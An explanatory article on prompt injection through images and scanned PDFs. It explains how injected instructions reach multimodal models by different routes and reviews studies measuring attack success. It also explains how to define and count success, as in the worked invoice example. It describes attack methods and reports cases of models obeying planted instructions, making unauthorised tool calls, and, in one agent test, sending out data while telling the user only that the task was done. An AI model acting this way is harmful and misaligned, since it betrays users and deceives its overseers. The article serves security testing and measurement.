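# Prompt injection through images and scanned documents: judging the evidence and testing a system

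## How an instruction in an image or a PDF reaches a model

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places an instruction inside material that an AI model will process, to change what the model does. The material can be a web page, an email, a document or a picture. Multimodal models, which take images as well as text as input, can usually read the words in a photograph or a scanned page, and they sometimes follow instructions printed there, even though neither the user nor the system's developer wrote them.

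In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in page images and gave them to six current models. The models complied in anywhere from none to 78% of trials, depending on the model and what the instruction asked for. Compliance can also depend on how a system processes a file, because two systems can accept the same PDF and pass quite different things to the model.

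### Injections, jailbreaks and false statements

Any system of this kind has a trusted task, meaning what its user and its developer asked the model to do. The developer's share usually sits in a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives ahead of everything else. Liu and colleagues write *S* for the system prompt, *Q* for the user's question, *D* for the outside document and *A* for an instruction that an attacker has inserted into the document. The model *M* then produces the response

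*y* = *M*(*S*, *Q*, *D* ⊕ *A*),

where ⊕ means insertion at some position. The document may supply facts for the answer. Nothing inside it has the authority to override *S* or *Q*, and an injection is an attempt to do exactly that.

The attempt can work because *M* gets all of this as a single input. The US standards institute NIST (2025) attributes the weakness to generative models merging the data and instruction channels, so that someone who controls only some of the data can still try to give the model instructions. Developers can use the system prompt to tell the model that the document is untrusted, as Liu and colleagues did in their experiments, but that warning is also text in the same input.

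In a jailbreak, the user tries to get output that the developer wants the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, the instruction comes from a third party, and the user is often harmed. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes the user as the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in an injection. People regularly mix up the terms, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained. NIST's vocabulary does little to help, because it uses "indirect prompt injection" for the third-party case and "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by users. Readers of a claim about prompt injection should therefore check who placed the instruction.

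False information is a separate problem from injected instructions. If an invoice shows the wrong bank account and the model copies that account into a payment form, the model has done its trusted task correctly on bad data. The invoice contains no instruction, so a defence that removed every instruction would leave the wrong account number in place. Some sentences are harder to classify. A note that this invoice replaces an earlier one is a claim about the world, though a careful clerk might act on it too, while a note on how the software should fill in its report is an instruction.

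### One invoice, several routes

Suppose a supplier sends a company a one-page invoice. An accounts clerk uploads it to a system whose trusted task is to report the supplier's name, the invoice number, the total and the due date. The invoice also contains an instruction to the software, in small print under the payment terms, to report something else. What the model receives depends on the route from the file to the model.

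On the page-image route, software first draws the page as a picture of a certain size. A vision encoder, a neural network that converts pictures into numbers, then turns the picture into a series of vectors, typically by cutting it into small patches. A further step maps these vectors into the space that the language model uses for text. (In LLaVA, an early open multimodal model, Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe this step as multiplication by a single matrix.) Text takes a shorter path: software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The language model then works on both together:

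output = decoder(text vectors ‖ image vectors),

where ‖ means that one series follows the other, and the decoder is the part that writes the answer token by token. At no point does any program convert the pictured words into characters. The model has learned to read them from the picture, an ability that OpenAI's *Images and vision* lists as a normal feature. For the invoice, then, the model receives the clerk's request as tokens and the page as image vectors. The total and the small print both arrive inside those image vectors, and nothing in them marks the small print as a stranger's order. The layout survives, at least roughly, so the model has some evidence that the sentence stood at the foot of the page in tiny type. If the software shrinks the picture too far, the sentence may become illegible.

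In optical character recognition (OCR), a separate program converts the pictured text into characters, and the model receives only the transcript. The injected sentence arrives as ordinary tokens, in the same form as the clerk's own request. The transcript omits type size and colour, and often the text's position on the page. The program may also misread a digit in the total or garble the small print. Liu and colleagues tested transcripts separately from page images, and one of their models, Qwen3-VL-8B, carried out instructions far more often from the transcripts than from the images.

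The remaining basic route uses a PDF's text layer, which is machine-readable text that can be stored alongside the visual content. A PDF viewer uses this layer when somebody searches the file or copies a paragraph. An extraction program takes the text from the layer and passes it to the model without using the page image. For an invoice exported from accounting software, the model would normally get the same words that the clerk sees, including the small print, but a text layer can differ from the visible page.

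A scanned document is a photograph of paper, and the PDF a scanner produces may hold one picture per page and no text. Many scanners and archive programs also run OCR on the picture and store the recognised characters, including any errors, as an invisible text layer in the same file so that people can search it. Two scans of the same invoice can therefore look identical on screen but give a model very different input.

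| Route | Invoice exported from software | Scan without a text layer | Scan with stored OCR text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Page image | Picture of the page | Picture of the page | Picture of the page |
| New OCR transcript | Recognised characters, perhaps with errors | Recognised characters, perhaps with errors | Recognised characters, perhaps with errors |
| Text layer | Characters as the software stored them | Nothing | Characters from the earlier OCR run, perhaps with errors |
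| Page image and text layer | Picture and stored characters | Picture only | Picture and earlier OCR characters |

The large providers use the combination in the last row for PDFs. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes turning each page into an image and supplying the extracted text next to it. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same arrangement for models with vision, whereas a Word or PowerPoint file yields only text. According to Google's *Document understanding*, Gemini models process pages as images, and from Gemini 3 onwards they also receive the text embedded in the PDF. (Google does not specify whether this includes OCR text stored behind a scan.) On such a system, the sentence on an exported invoice reaches the model both as text and as part of an image, which an experiment using only page images does not test.

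A minor setting or the length of a PDF can determine whether a model receives page images or only extracted text, with no sign to the user. Anthropic explains that on Amazon's Bedrock platform, one of the programming interfaces passes on only extracted text unless the developer turns on the seemingly unrelated citations feature. The difference is visible in the bill, since a three-page PDF uses about 1,000 tokens as text and about 7,000 with the page images. In the Claude app, according to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, the model gets text and visuals from PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text from those of 101 to 1,000 pages. If page 60 of a 150-page bundle were the clerk's invoice, scanned with no text layer, presumably neither an instruction on it nor the total would reach the model.

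An error message sometimes shows how a file reaches the model. Alabdullah (2025), a customer of Microsoft's Azure service, sent GPT-4.1 a single PDF of about 20 pages and got an error for sending 20 images, when the maximum was ten. As far as he knew, he had sent no images. A Microsoft moderator replied that a 160-page text-only PDF had worked in testing, but that PDFs consisting only of images produced this error.

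For these reasons, a test result applies to a configuration (the model version, route, system prompt, image settings, tools and filters) rather than to a model. To learn what the sentence on the invoice did, a tester also needs a clean baseline, which is the same trial without the injected instruction, because a system that misreports totals on clean invoices will misreport them on doctored ones too. The tester also has to measure utility, meaning how well the system still does its trusted task, because a filter that rejected every invoice would stop all injections but be useless to the clerk.

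### Readable text and computed pixel changes

The sentence on the invoice is readable text that a person with good eyes could find. Some injected text is so faint that people overlook it, but it still consists of letters, and a model that picks it up does so by reading them.

Another kind of attack uses no written text. An attacker computes small changes to a picture's pixels that steer a particular model, while a person still sees the original picture, perhaps with some odd-looking patches. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this in July 2023 with LLaVA and PandaGPT, another open model. Their altered pictures made the models produce text that the researchers had chosen, or follow an instruction for the rest of the conversation, while still answering questions about the picture. The researchers also tried writing the instruction on the picture, but this did not work on either model. Since a model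 can have one weakness without the other, a study of computed changes is poor evidence about readable text.

The 2023 results were proofs of concept. The researchers needed full access to the models' internals, gave examples but no success rates, and set no limit on how visible the changes could be. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later produced natural-looking images that gave a model's answers a chosen style, sentiment or political slant. They report that explicit written instructions could not produce some of these effects.

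An OCR program extracts characters, and computed changes of this sort normally contain none, so they should be a concern mainly where the model receives the picture itself. Readable text can reach the model by every route.

### Early demonstrations and measurements, 2021 to 2024

Researchers noticed that image models could read text before anyone worried about instructions in pictures. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with descriptions. Alec Radford, who had developed CLIP, observed that it was using text in pictures to classify them, and he suggested attacks that exploited this. In the best-known example, which The Decoder reported at the time, CLIP identified an apple as an iPod because it had a handwritten note reading "iPod" on it. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household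 robots, cites a later benchmark in which misleading text still lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. These "typographic attacks" give the model a false label rather than an instruction.

Prompt injection through images became a worry once chat models accepted them. The survey *Unbridled Icarus* (2024) lists a 2023 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on such attacks in Google's Bard. Willison's *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (14 October 2023) collected several demonstrations against OpenAI's new image-capable model. In the simplest, the model obeyed the text in a picture and ignored the user's request to describe it. In another, an apparently blank square led the model to advertise a sale. In the most serious, by Rehberger, a picture caused the model to leak a summary of the user's earlier conversation to a server he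 controlled. Each was a single demonstration, so they prove that these attacks are possible but don't measure how often they succeed.

Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, measured how often models follow an instruction written on a picture instead of the user's request. They took 500 photographs with several possible tasks for each, and picked two at random. They gave the model one task as the user's text request and wrote the other onto the picture, along with an instruction to do only that task. They counted an attack as successful if the model answered only the task in the picture and answered it correctly. GPT-4V switched tasks in 17% of cases and got about 93% of those right. Its attack success rate (the share of trials that meet a study's definition of success) was therefore 15.8%, or 79 cases out of 500.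 Google's Gemini reached 6.6%, and three open models stayed below 2%.

The 17% is probably more reliable than the 15.8%. OpenAI's own models did the scoring, and one of the researchers who checked samples by hand agreed with 88% of their verdicts on which task the tested model had answered, but only 69% of those on whether the answer was correct. Kimura and colleagues also found that models with better character recognition were easier to hijack, with a correlation of 0.86. That fits the failure of written instructions on LLaVA a year earlier, but the correlation is based on five models.

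There are other reasons to be careful with the figure. The images were photographs with added text, which are very different from invoices. The attack was also fixed, meaning that it always used the same wording to tell the model to switch tasks. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises after seeing how the system responds, might have succeeded more often. However, adding one line to the system prompt reduced GPT-4V's rate to 1.8%.

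GPT-4V dates from 2023, so its 15.8% doesn't predict how a current system will behave. The closest equivalent in Liu and colleagues' 2026 experiments is an instruction to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. Qwen3-VL-8B followed it on 78% of page images, and the other five models each followed it on about 1% or less.

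## Deciding what counts as a successful injection

The 78% figure for Qwen3-VL-8B covers only replaced answers. Liu and colleagues found that the same model complied on only 5% of page images when the instruction asked it to add a line below the correct answer instead. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite added the line on 47% of page images but almost never replaced its answer. Which model is more vulnerable therefore depends on which outcome the reader cares about.

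An attack success rate means little unless readers know which outcome the researchers counted as a success, which trials they included in the total, and how often the same outcome occurs on clean files.

### One hundred invented responses

Suppose a tester gives the clerk's system 100 invoices, each with an instruction to report a certain code in place of the supplier, invoice number, total and due date. The tester also runs each invoice without the instruction and compares the answers. The results (which are invented) look like this:

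| What the system did | Responses |
| --- | --- |
| Gave the same details as for the clean invoice | 50 |
| Gave different details, with no trace of the code | 18 |
| Gave the correct details and added the code | 6 |
| Gave the code instead of the details | 6 |
| Gave no answer, because a filter rejected the file | 20 |

The success rate is 30% if any changed answer counts, 12% if the code has to appear, and 6% if the code has to replace the details. If two of those last six codes contain a wrong character, requiring an exact copy lowers the rate to 4%.

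Excluding the 20 rejected files raises the three main rates to 37.5%, 15% and 7.5%. The clerk's company should probably include them, since the filter is part of its configuration. Someone studying the model should leave them out, because the model never received them.

If the tester ran the clean invoices a second time and 20 of the 100 answers differed from the first run, most of the 18 changed answers would probably be ordinary variation, and the 30% would mainly reflect the system's unreliability. The 12% would still be valid, because the code never appears in a clean run. Baselines matter most when the outcome also happens without an attack. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) counted only the rise in missed lesions over the clean baseline, because the models already missed 17% to 41% of lesions with no injection.

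### Disturbed answers and delivered content

In practice, different definitions can give results that differ by far more than a factor of five. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) used computed pixel changes rather than readable text. It combined a published method that computes a picture to push several models towards a chosen phrase with another that transfers the effect to an ordinary image as faint noise. The seven target phrases included a web address, a request for a card number and a false claim about an election. The seven images were three photographs and four screenshots or documents, including a scanned shipping bill.

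They prepared the attack against groups of two, three and four open models. They then asked every model in each group 15 harmless questions about the clean and the altered version of each image:

7 phrases × 7 images × (2 + 3 + 4) models × 15 questions = 6,615 pairs of answers.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, scored each pair on two scales. The influence scale rates how far the answer moved from the clean one as none, slight, substantial or complete. The injection scale rates whether the attacker's content appeared in the answer. "Confirmed" means that the phrase appeared word for word or nearly so, "partial" that the answer contained the same kind of content in other words, and "weak" that it contained a fragment of the theme. Separately, a program compared the two texts and counted the answer as disturbed if their similarity was below 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

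BLIP-2, one of the four models, accounted for a third of the pairs and only repeated the question for both clean and altered images. The last column of this table therefore excludes it.

| Outcome | All 6,615 pairs | The 4,410 pairs without BLIP-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disturbed, by text similarity | 66.4% | 99.5% |
| Substantially or completely changed, by the judge | 46.6% | 70% |
| Any target-related content | 0.756% (50 pairs) | 1.13% |
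| Partial or confirmed | 0.287% (19 pairs) | 0.43% |
| Confirmed | 0.030% (2 pairs) | 0.045% |

So the same experiment supports a claim that the attack works two thirds of the time and a claim that it practically never works. Liu and Lao put the gap between disturbance and injection at about 90-fold, which compares the text-similarity figure with the 50 pairs. With the judge's figure for substantial changes, it is about 62-fold. (Parts of their discussion give injection rates of 0.4% or 0.2%, which don't match their own results tables.)

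They also suggest that BLIP-2's architecture might protect it. That seems premature, because if a model doesn't describe the picture even without noise, we can't tell whether noise would have changed its description.

The categories between "none" and "confirmed" are loose. In one partial case, the target was a request for a card number, and the model described the shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number and a bank name. A small model could make that mistake only because the noise made the bill harder to read. In one weak case, the model described a photograph as a collage of text that included the word "PRESIDENT", and this counted towards the election claim. Comparing these results with those from random noise of the same strength would help show how many had anything to do with the target.

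The claim most relevant to scans is that injections cluster on documents and screenshots, but the counts support it only in part. Target-related content of any kind appeared in 0.77% of pairs for documents and screenshots and 0.74% for photographs, which is no real difference. The clearer cases do seem to come from screenshots and documents. In both confirmed cases, the web address appeared in an answer about a screenshot.

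Liu and Lao checked their judge against what they call a human labeller, but the labeller was another model, Claude Opus 4.7. On the injection scale, the two models' agreement over 110 pairs gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance. By convention, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". However, only around ten of the 110 pairs contained any injected content, and the researchers had added ten known cases by hand to get that many. DeepSeek gave a lower score than Claude to two of three partial cases and two of six weak ones, and raised no false alarms, from which they conclude that their injection rates are, if anything, too low.

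The check is too small to support that conclusion. Zero false alarms in roughly 100 pairs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the judge would wrongly flag nearly 200 of the 6,615 pairs, about four times the 50 it flagged in total. The answers are public, so anyone who doubts the figure can read all 50.

All four models are small and open, with under four billion parameters each. The study covers only one type of attack, and the second step of that attack tends to blur the chosen phrase. The only larger model tested was GPT-4o, in a single manual upload of the most successful picture. It detected the distortion, read the picture correctly and did not give the web address. The 0.030% therefore doesn't estimate how often readable instructions on a page would succeed. Liu and Lao criticise earlier studies with success rates of 60% to 80%, but they did not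 re-score those studies, many of which measured jailbreaks. Their result shows that, at least for this kind of attack, a disturbed answer is very poor evidence that the instruction was delivered.

### A ladder of outcomes

The models in *VisInject* could only answer questions. An agent can also use tools such as email or payment software, so it can do more damage. Studies of agents have to decide whether an attempted action counts as a successful injection.

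Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, used both definitions. On their DirectInject benchmark, an attack succeeds if the model makes a working call to the tool the attacker wanted, whatever arguments, such as the amount or account number, it supplies. On AgentDojo, a simulated office and banking environment, the agent has to complete the attacker's goal with the right arguments, so a transfer to the wrong account counts as a failure. When they also counted attempts on AgentDojo, the attack success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro for instructions in images rose from 41.5% to 47.7%, and no other model's rate rose by more.

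*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a computer or a browser. It reported the share of its 306 cases in which the agent attempted the attacker's task and, separately, the share in which the agent completed it. Agents sometimes carried out only part of the task, which can still do harm, and a count of completed attacks alone would miss those cases.

Checking only the name of the tool can greatly overstate how often injections succeed. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, scored the same 258 recorded attacks on text-only agents in two ways. The success rate was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's target tool counted, but 1.2% when the arguments also had to match the attacker's goal. The rates differed because the user's own task often needed the same tool, so the first method counted an agent as compromised even if it ignored the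 injection and did its job.

These outcomes form a rough ladder, here with the clerk's invoice as the example:

| Outcome | On the invoice | Where studies count it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer changes | The reported total differs from the clean run | Liu and Lao (influence) |
| The attacker's content appears in the answer | The details are right, but a code follows them | Liu and Lao (injection); Liu and colleagues (added line, changed format) |
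| The trusted task is replaced | The system reports only the code | Liu and colleagues (replaced answer); Kimura and colleagues |
| The agent attempts an unauthorised tool call | The system tries to make a payment nobody asked for | Zhang and colleagues (DirectInject); Cao and colleagues (attempts) |
| The agent completes the action | The money goes to the attacker's account | Zhang and colleagues (AgentDojo); Cao and colleagues (completed attacks); Shaw |

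An attack can skip rungs. An agent can report all four invoice details correctly and also send an email to a stranger, which is why DirectInject scores the user's task separately from the attack. In the one attack that worked on GPT-5.6 Terra in Shaw's tests without a defence, the agent sent out the data and told the user only that the requested task was done. A tester who read the answers but not the tool records would have missed it. The rungs also don't reliably rank harm, since a wrong total on a large invoice may do more harm than an unwanted calendar entry.

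Testers also have to decide whether an attempt counts as a success or the model must reproduce the attacker's target exactly. Liu and colleagues measured both. When the target was a random string on a page image, Qwen3-VL-8B attempted nearly every replacement but copied the string exactly in only 73% of trials. In their experiment with OCR transcripts, correcting the recognition errors inside the injected instruction raised exact copies by 14 percentage points. Attempts rose by about 3 points, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance.

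Which definition of success to use depends on the attack. If the attack relies on the system copying a bank account number or web address, one wrong character will usually make it fail. If the instruction is to approve the invoice, the system has nothing to copy, so an attempt to approve it counts as success.

### Which trials belong in the denominator

Some trials test nothing because the injected instruction never reaches the model. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, the software failed to deliver 39 of the 43 injected instructions but counted all 43 as attacks. That benchmark had reported a 62.8% success rate against Llama 3.1 8B. After delivery and scoring were fixed, the model encountered the injected text in 41 of 43 cases and followed it in none. The same fault could easily give false reassurance about scans. If a tester puts an instruction on a scanned page but the system passes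 only extracted text to the model, the attack will fail every time.

A model can also appear secure because it is unable to carry out the injected instructions. One of Shaw's models, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, could not make tool calls, so he reported its security as unmeasurable. Zhang and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded under the default system prompt, but the agent often put off financial tasks that lacked detail, so they used a prompt that told it to act without asking for clarification.

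Researchers differ in how they count blocked and unfinished responses. Liu and colleagues marked responses that hit the length limit as unknown and excluded them. In a side experiment with audio, Zhang and colleagues kept an attack wording in the text condition even though the provider's interface rejected it before it reached the model. The reported rate was 50.5% over seven wordings, and without the rejected one it would presumably be about 59%. If a study reports the number of unknown responses, readers can calculate the rate twice, counting them all as failures and then all as successes. If the two rates support different conclusions, the study is inconclusive.

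A reported success rate may not be the rate per attempt. Zhang and colleagues tried seven wordings on each of 56 combinations of user task and attacker's goal, for 392 trials, but their main results count a combination as compromised if any wording worked. GPT-5.4 mini's rate for text was 75% by that count, and 40.8% in another comparison that averaged over three of the wordings. The 75% figure suits a defender who expects several attempts, while 40.8% is closer to the chance that one attempt succeeds.

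Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise jailbreak studies for comparing these two kinds of rate directly. They found a published comparison between a method with 392 attempts per request and one with a single attempt. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

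### Errors by automated judges

Few researchers read thousands of responses themselves, so a language model often decides which attacks succeeded. Let α be the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly calls successes, and β the share of successful attacks that it misses. Then, on average,

reported rate = (1 − β) × true rate + α × (1 − true rate).

*ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks, gives realistic values for α and β. Compared with human labels on 279 responses, its judge wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless ones (α = 9.6%) and missed 18 of 122 violations (β = 14.8%). With these error rates, a true rate of 50% would be measured as 47%, which hardly matters, but a true rate of 1% would be measured as about 10%. Measuring rare outcomes therefore requires a judge with almost no false alarms, or a person who reads every response the judge flags as a success.

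A comparison between systems can be unfair even if the same judge scores both. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each system. The measured success rates are still 46% for one and 60% for the other, because on the second the judge counts more failed attacks as successes and misses fewer real successes. Researchers should therefore report both kinds of error for each system they compare, not just the judge's overall accuracy.

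Judges can do much worse than in these examples. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of text jailbreaks, compared four automated judges of harmfulness with 6,642 human labels and reports that on average they did only slightly better than chance. The sample contained only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which probably made the task harder than usual. Whether a response is harmful is also a vaguer question than whether it contains a certain code.

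Judges seem to disagree most about partial successes. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two judges scored the same 14,560 runs of an agent. Their rates of full success were similar, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but the first judge found partial compliance in 2.0% of runs and the second in 7.3%. If partial compliance counts as success, the total is 7.6% with the first judge and 12.6% with the second.

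Testers can avoid much of this trouble by choosing an outcome that a simple program can check. For added lines and changed formats, Liu and colleagues used a marker that appeared nowhere in the question, the document or the reference answers. Its presence in a response is therefore hard to explain except by the injection. A text search will still miss a miscopied marker, and for tool calls the program has to check the arguments as well as the name of the tool.

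## Comparing an instruction sent as text with the same instruction sent as a page image

Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the same documents as page images and as plain text. The model added the attacker's line on 47% of the page images and 94% of the time with plain text, so the 47% is not evidence of a special weakness to instructions in pictures. Without a text version for comparison, nobody can tell from a success rate on images whether the image made any difference.

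### What a paired design isolates

In a paired design, researchers keep the document, the user's question and the injected instruction the same and change only the route. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the two responses are

*y*(text) = *M*(*S*, *Q*, *D* ⊕ *A*)

*y*(image) = *M*(*S*, *Q*, *R*(*D* ⊕ *A*)),

where *R* is a program that draws the text as page images. The effect of the route is the success rate with images minus the success rate with text. A persuasive wording can't explain a difference, because both versions have the same wording, and neither can a difficult document or an easy question.

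The design doesn't separate the different effects of *R*. A model may read an image less accurately than text, or it may read the image perfectly but be less likely to follow the instruction in it. Either would lower the rate for images.

A difference in rates also hides which attacks succeeded. Suppose a tester sends 100 invoices by both routes, and the injection works on 60 as text and 25 as images. Two very different sets of (invented) results fit those totals:

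| Injection works | Scenario A | Scenario B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By both routes | 25 | 10 |
| Only as text | 35 | 50 |
| Only as an image | 0 | 15 |
| By neither route | 40 | 25 |

In scenario B, a company that switched from text to images would stop 50 attacks and let in 15 new ones. The main tables of the two studies below give only the totals, so they can't rule out new attacks like these except where the image rate is zero.

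Only the route by which the instruction arrives must change, and it is easy to change something else by accident. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) re-examines an earlier experiment on whether models believe a picture or a text that contradicts it. In that experiment, swapping the order of picture and text also moved the task instructions, which stayed with the text. New tests on Qwen2.5-VL showed that moving the instructions can reverse the conclusion about which order favours the picture.

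DirectInject, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, may have a mild form of this problem. In the text version, the document follows the user's request in the same block of text. In the image version, it is a separate attachment, so the model also gets a clearer boundary between request and document. The clearer boundary can't fully explain their results, because they also found a gap on AgentDojo, where the document arrives in a tool's output in both versions. Liu and colleagues marked the document's boundaries in both versions.

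### Fixed attacks on ten models

Zhang and colleagues began with a test that involved no attack. They wrote 21 pairs of harmless instructions that no single answer can satisfy, such as replying in French and replying in German. Six models followed a lone instruction almost every time, whether it came as text or in a picture. When a model received one instruction by each route, it usually followed the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 was twice as likely to follow the text as the picture, and Kimi-K2.6 was 300 times as likely. (With 420 queries per model, a ratio of 300 means that Kimi followed the picture about once, so the exact number isn't worth much.)

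They then ran fixed attacks on ten models. DirectInject combines four documents (an article, some code, a CV and an email) with 14 unauthorised tool calls, such as transferring money or deleting a file, for 56 combinations. The trusted task is to summarise the document and answer three questions about it. AgentDojo adds 130 combinations in which an agent encounters the instruction while using its tools, for instance in an email it opens. In the image version, software rendered the document or every tool output as an image, while the system prompt and the user's request stayed as text.

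The table shows the share of combinations in which at least one of seven wordings worked.

| Model | DirectInject, text → image | AgentDojo, text → image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% → 0% | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% | 0.8% → 0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3% → 0% | 14.6% → 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% → 0% | 29.2% → 7.7% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% → 58.9% | 60.8% → 22.3% |
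| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% → 7.1% | 50.8% → 12.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% → 64.3% | 32.3% → 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% → 55.4% | 83.1% → 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% → 46.4% | 90.0% → 49.2% |

Images had the lower attack success rate in 18 of the 20 comparisons, and in the other two both rates were zero. The size of the reduction varied widely. On DirectInject, using images cut GPT-5.4 mini's rate to zero, while Grok 4.3 still made the attacker's tool call in almost two thirds of combinations. On AgentDojo, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate halved but was still higher than GPT-5.4 mini's rate for text. GPT-5.5's rate on DirectInject could not fall because none of the text attacks had worked.

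Zero successes in 56 combinations is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%. That upper limit is probably higher, because the 56 combinations share only four documents.

Counting a combination as compromised if any wording works can also understate how much sending the instruction as an image lowers the success rate. With seven attempts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 100% as text, the maximum possible, to 46.4% as an image, a drop of about half. Averaged over three of the wordings, its rate on DirectInject fell from 66.3% to 16.3%, a drop of three quarters.

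The choice of wordings may bias the comparison in the other direction, towards text. A coding agent tried more than 30 and kept the seven that most consistently triggered unauthorised tool calls. Some of the seven imitate the formatting that software uses to separate messages, which probably works better as text than in an image. If the selection favoured text, the gap would be smaller for instructions written for page images. Attacks that Zhang and colleagues later tuned for images succeeded more often on some models.

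### Three kinds of instruction on six models

Liu and colleagues used 191 English sources, each with a question and reference answers: 80 research papers, 69 documents from various fields and 42 sets of passages with questions that need evidence from several places. Their main experiment did not require an agent or a tool. The injected instruction was to add a line with a marker below the answer, to put the answer into a set format that included the marker, or to replace the answer with a fixed phrase.

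The researchers averaged the results for two wordings of each instruction instead of counting a success if either wording worked, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues.

| Model | Added line, text → image | Changed format, text → image | Replaced answer, text → image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78% → 5.01% | 71.72% → 11.35% | 98.73% → 77.96% |
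| GPT-5-nano | 77.95% → 0% | 72.12% → 0% | 29.53% → 1.12% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.46% → 0% | 5.11% → 0% | 0.93% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97% → 47.27% | 97.85% → 59.79% | 30.57% → 0.24% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.10% → 4.48% | 61.63% → 1.92% | 0.24% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87% → 0.61% | 89.26% → 6.69% | 3.60% → 0% |

The rate was lower for images than for text in all 18 comparisons. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell by 69 percentage points for added lines but only 21 for replaced answers.

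Replacing an answer should be harder for an attacker than adding a line, because the added line leaves the user's request intact. The other five models fit this pattern when they received text, but Qwen did the opposite. The table doesn't show why, because the instructions differed in more than the change they asked for. The added line contained a marker unique to each document, while the replacement was always the same English phrase. Pairing makes the comparison between text and images fair, but it doesn't correct for these differences between instructions. With other wordings and placements, Qwen's gap between text and images disappeared for some instructions.

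The text rates also matter when deciding whether to switch from text to images. For added lines, GPT-5-nano's rate fell from 78% in text to zero in images, while Claude Haiku 5.5's fell from only 2.5% to zero, so the switch would hardly be worth the trouble for Haiku.

Poor question answering on page images doesn't explain the gap between text and image. Liu and colleagues looked at the 46 sources where Qwen's answers got a perfect score in both formats, and it still added the line in 72.39% of text trials and 3.37% of image trials. However, a model can read the sentence that contains the answer and miss the one that contains the injection.

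### The cost to the trusted task

Switching from text to images did little to reduce how well models answered simple questions about a document. Without an attack, all ten models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 100% on the DirectInject questions with both text and images.

Liu and colleagues scored answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of words in the response that also occur in the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference answer's words that the response contains):

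F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Their utility ratio is the F1 score with images divided by the F1 score with text. On the original questions, it was between 93% and 102% for all six models. They then wrote one new question per source that required combining two pieces of evidence. On these questions, Qwen scored 59.22 with text and 36.71 with images, a ratio of 61.99%. GPT-5-nano's ratio was 89.35%, and the other four models' ratios were between 97% and 103%.

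An accounts clerk could easily have a question that requires combining details from different parts of a document. For example, if an invoice gives its date at the top and "payment within 30 days" at the bottom, finding the due date requires both. Switching to this route would lower Qwen's score on such questions by more than a third, and the model would still replace most of its answers when told to.

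The effect on agents depends on whether they have to copy text exactly. Zhang and colleagues tested three models without attacks, drawing every tool output as an image. On τ²-Bench, a simulation of customer service, success fell by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes real software faults, the results were mixed:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, text → image | Edits that failed because the quoted code didn't match |
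| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 65% → 65% | 3.8% → 14.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% → 56% | 12.9% → 36.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% → 57% | 0.8% → 37.4% |

To edit a file, the agent has to quote the code it wants to change, and a single missing underscore makes the edit fail. An agent can try again, which is presumably how Kimi kept its score. The sample had only 100 faults, so chance may explain part of the nine- and ten-point losses, but the failed edits are a plausible cause.

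Invoices also contain strings that must be exact. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to transcribe images of AgentDojo pages, every model got at least 97% of words right. But accuracy on words containing digits or belonging to email and web addresses was 92.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 92.5% for GPT-5.4 nano, with many errors in long runs of digits. If a model miscounts the zeros in an account number, a payment to an attacker might fail, but so would a legitimate payment to the supplier.

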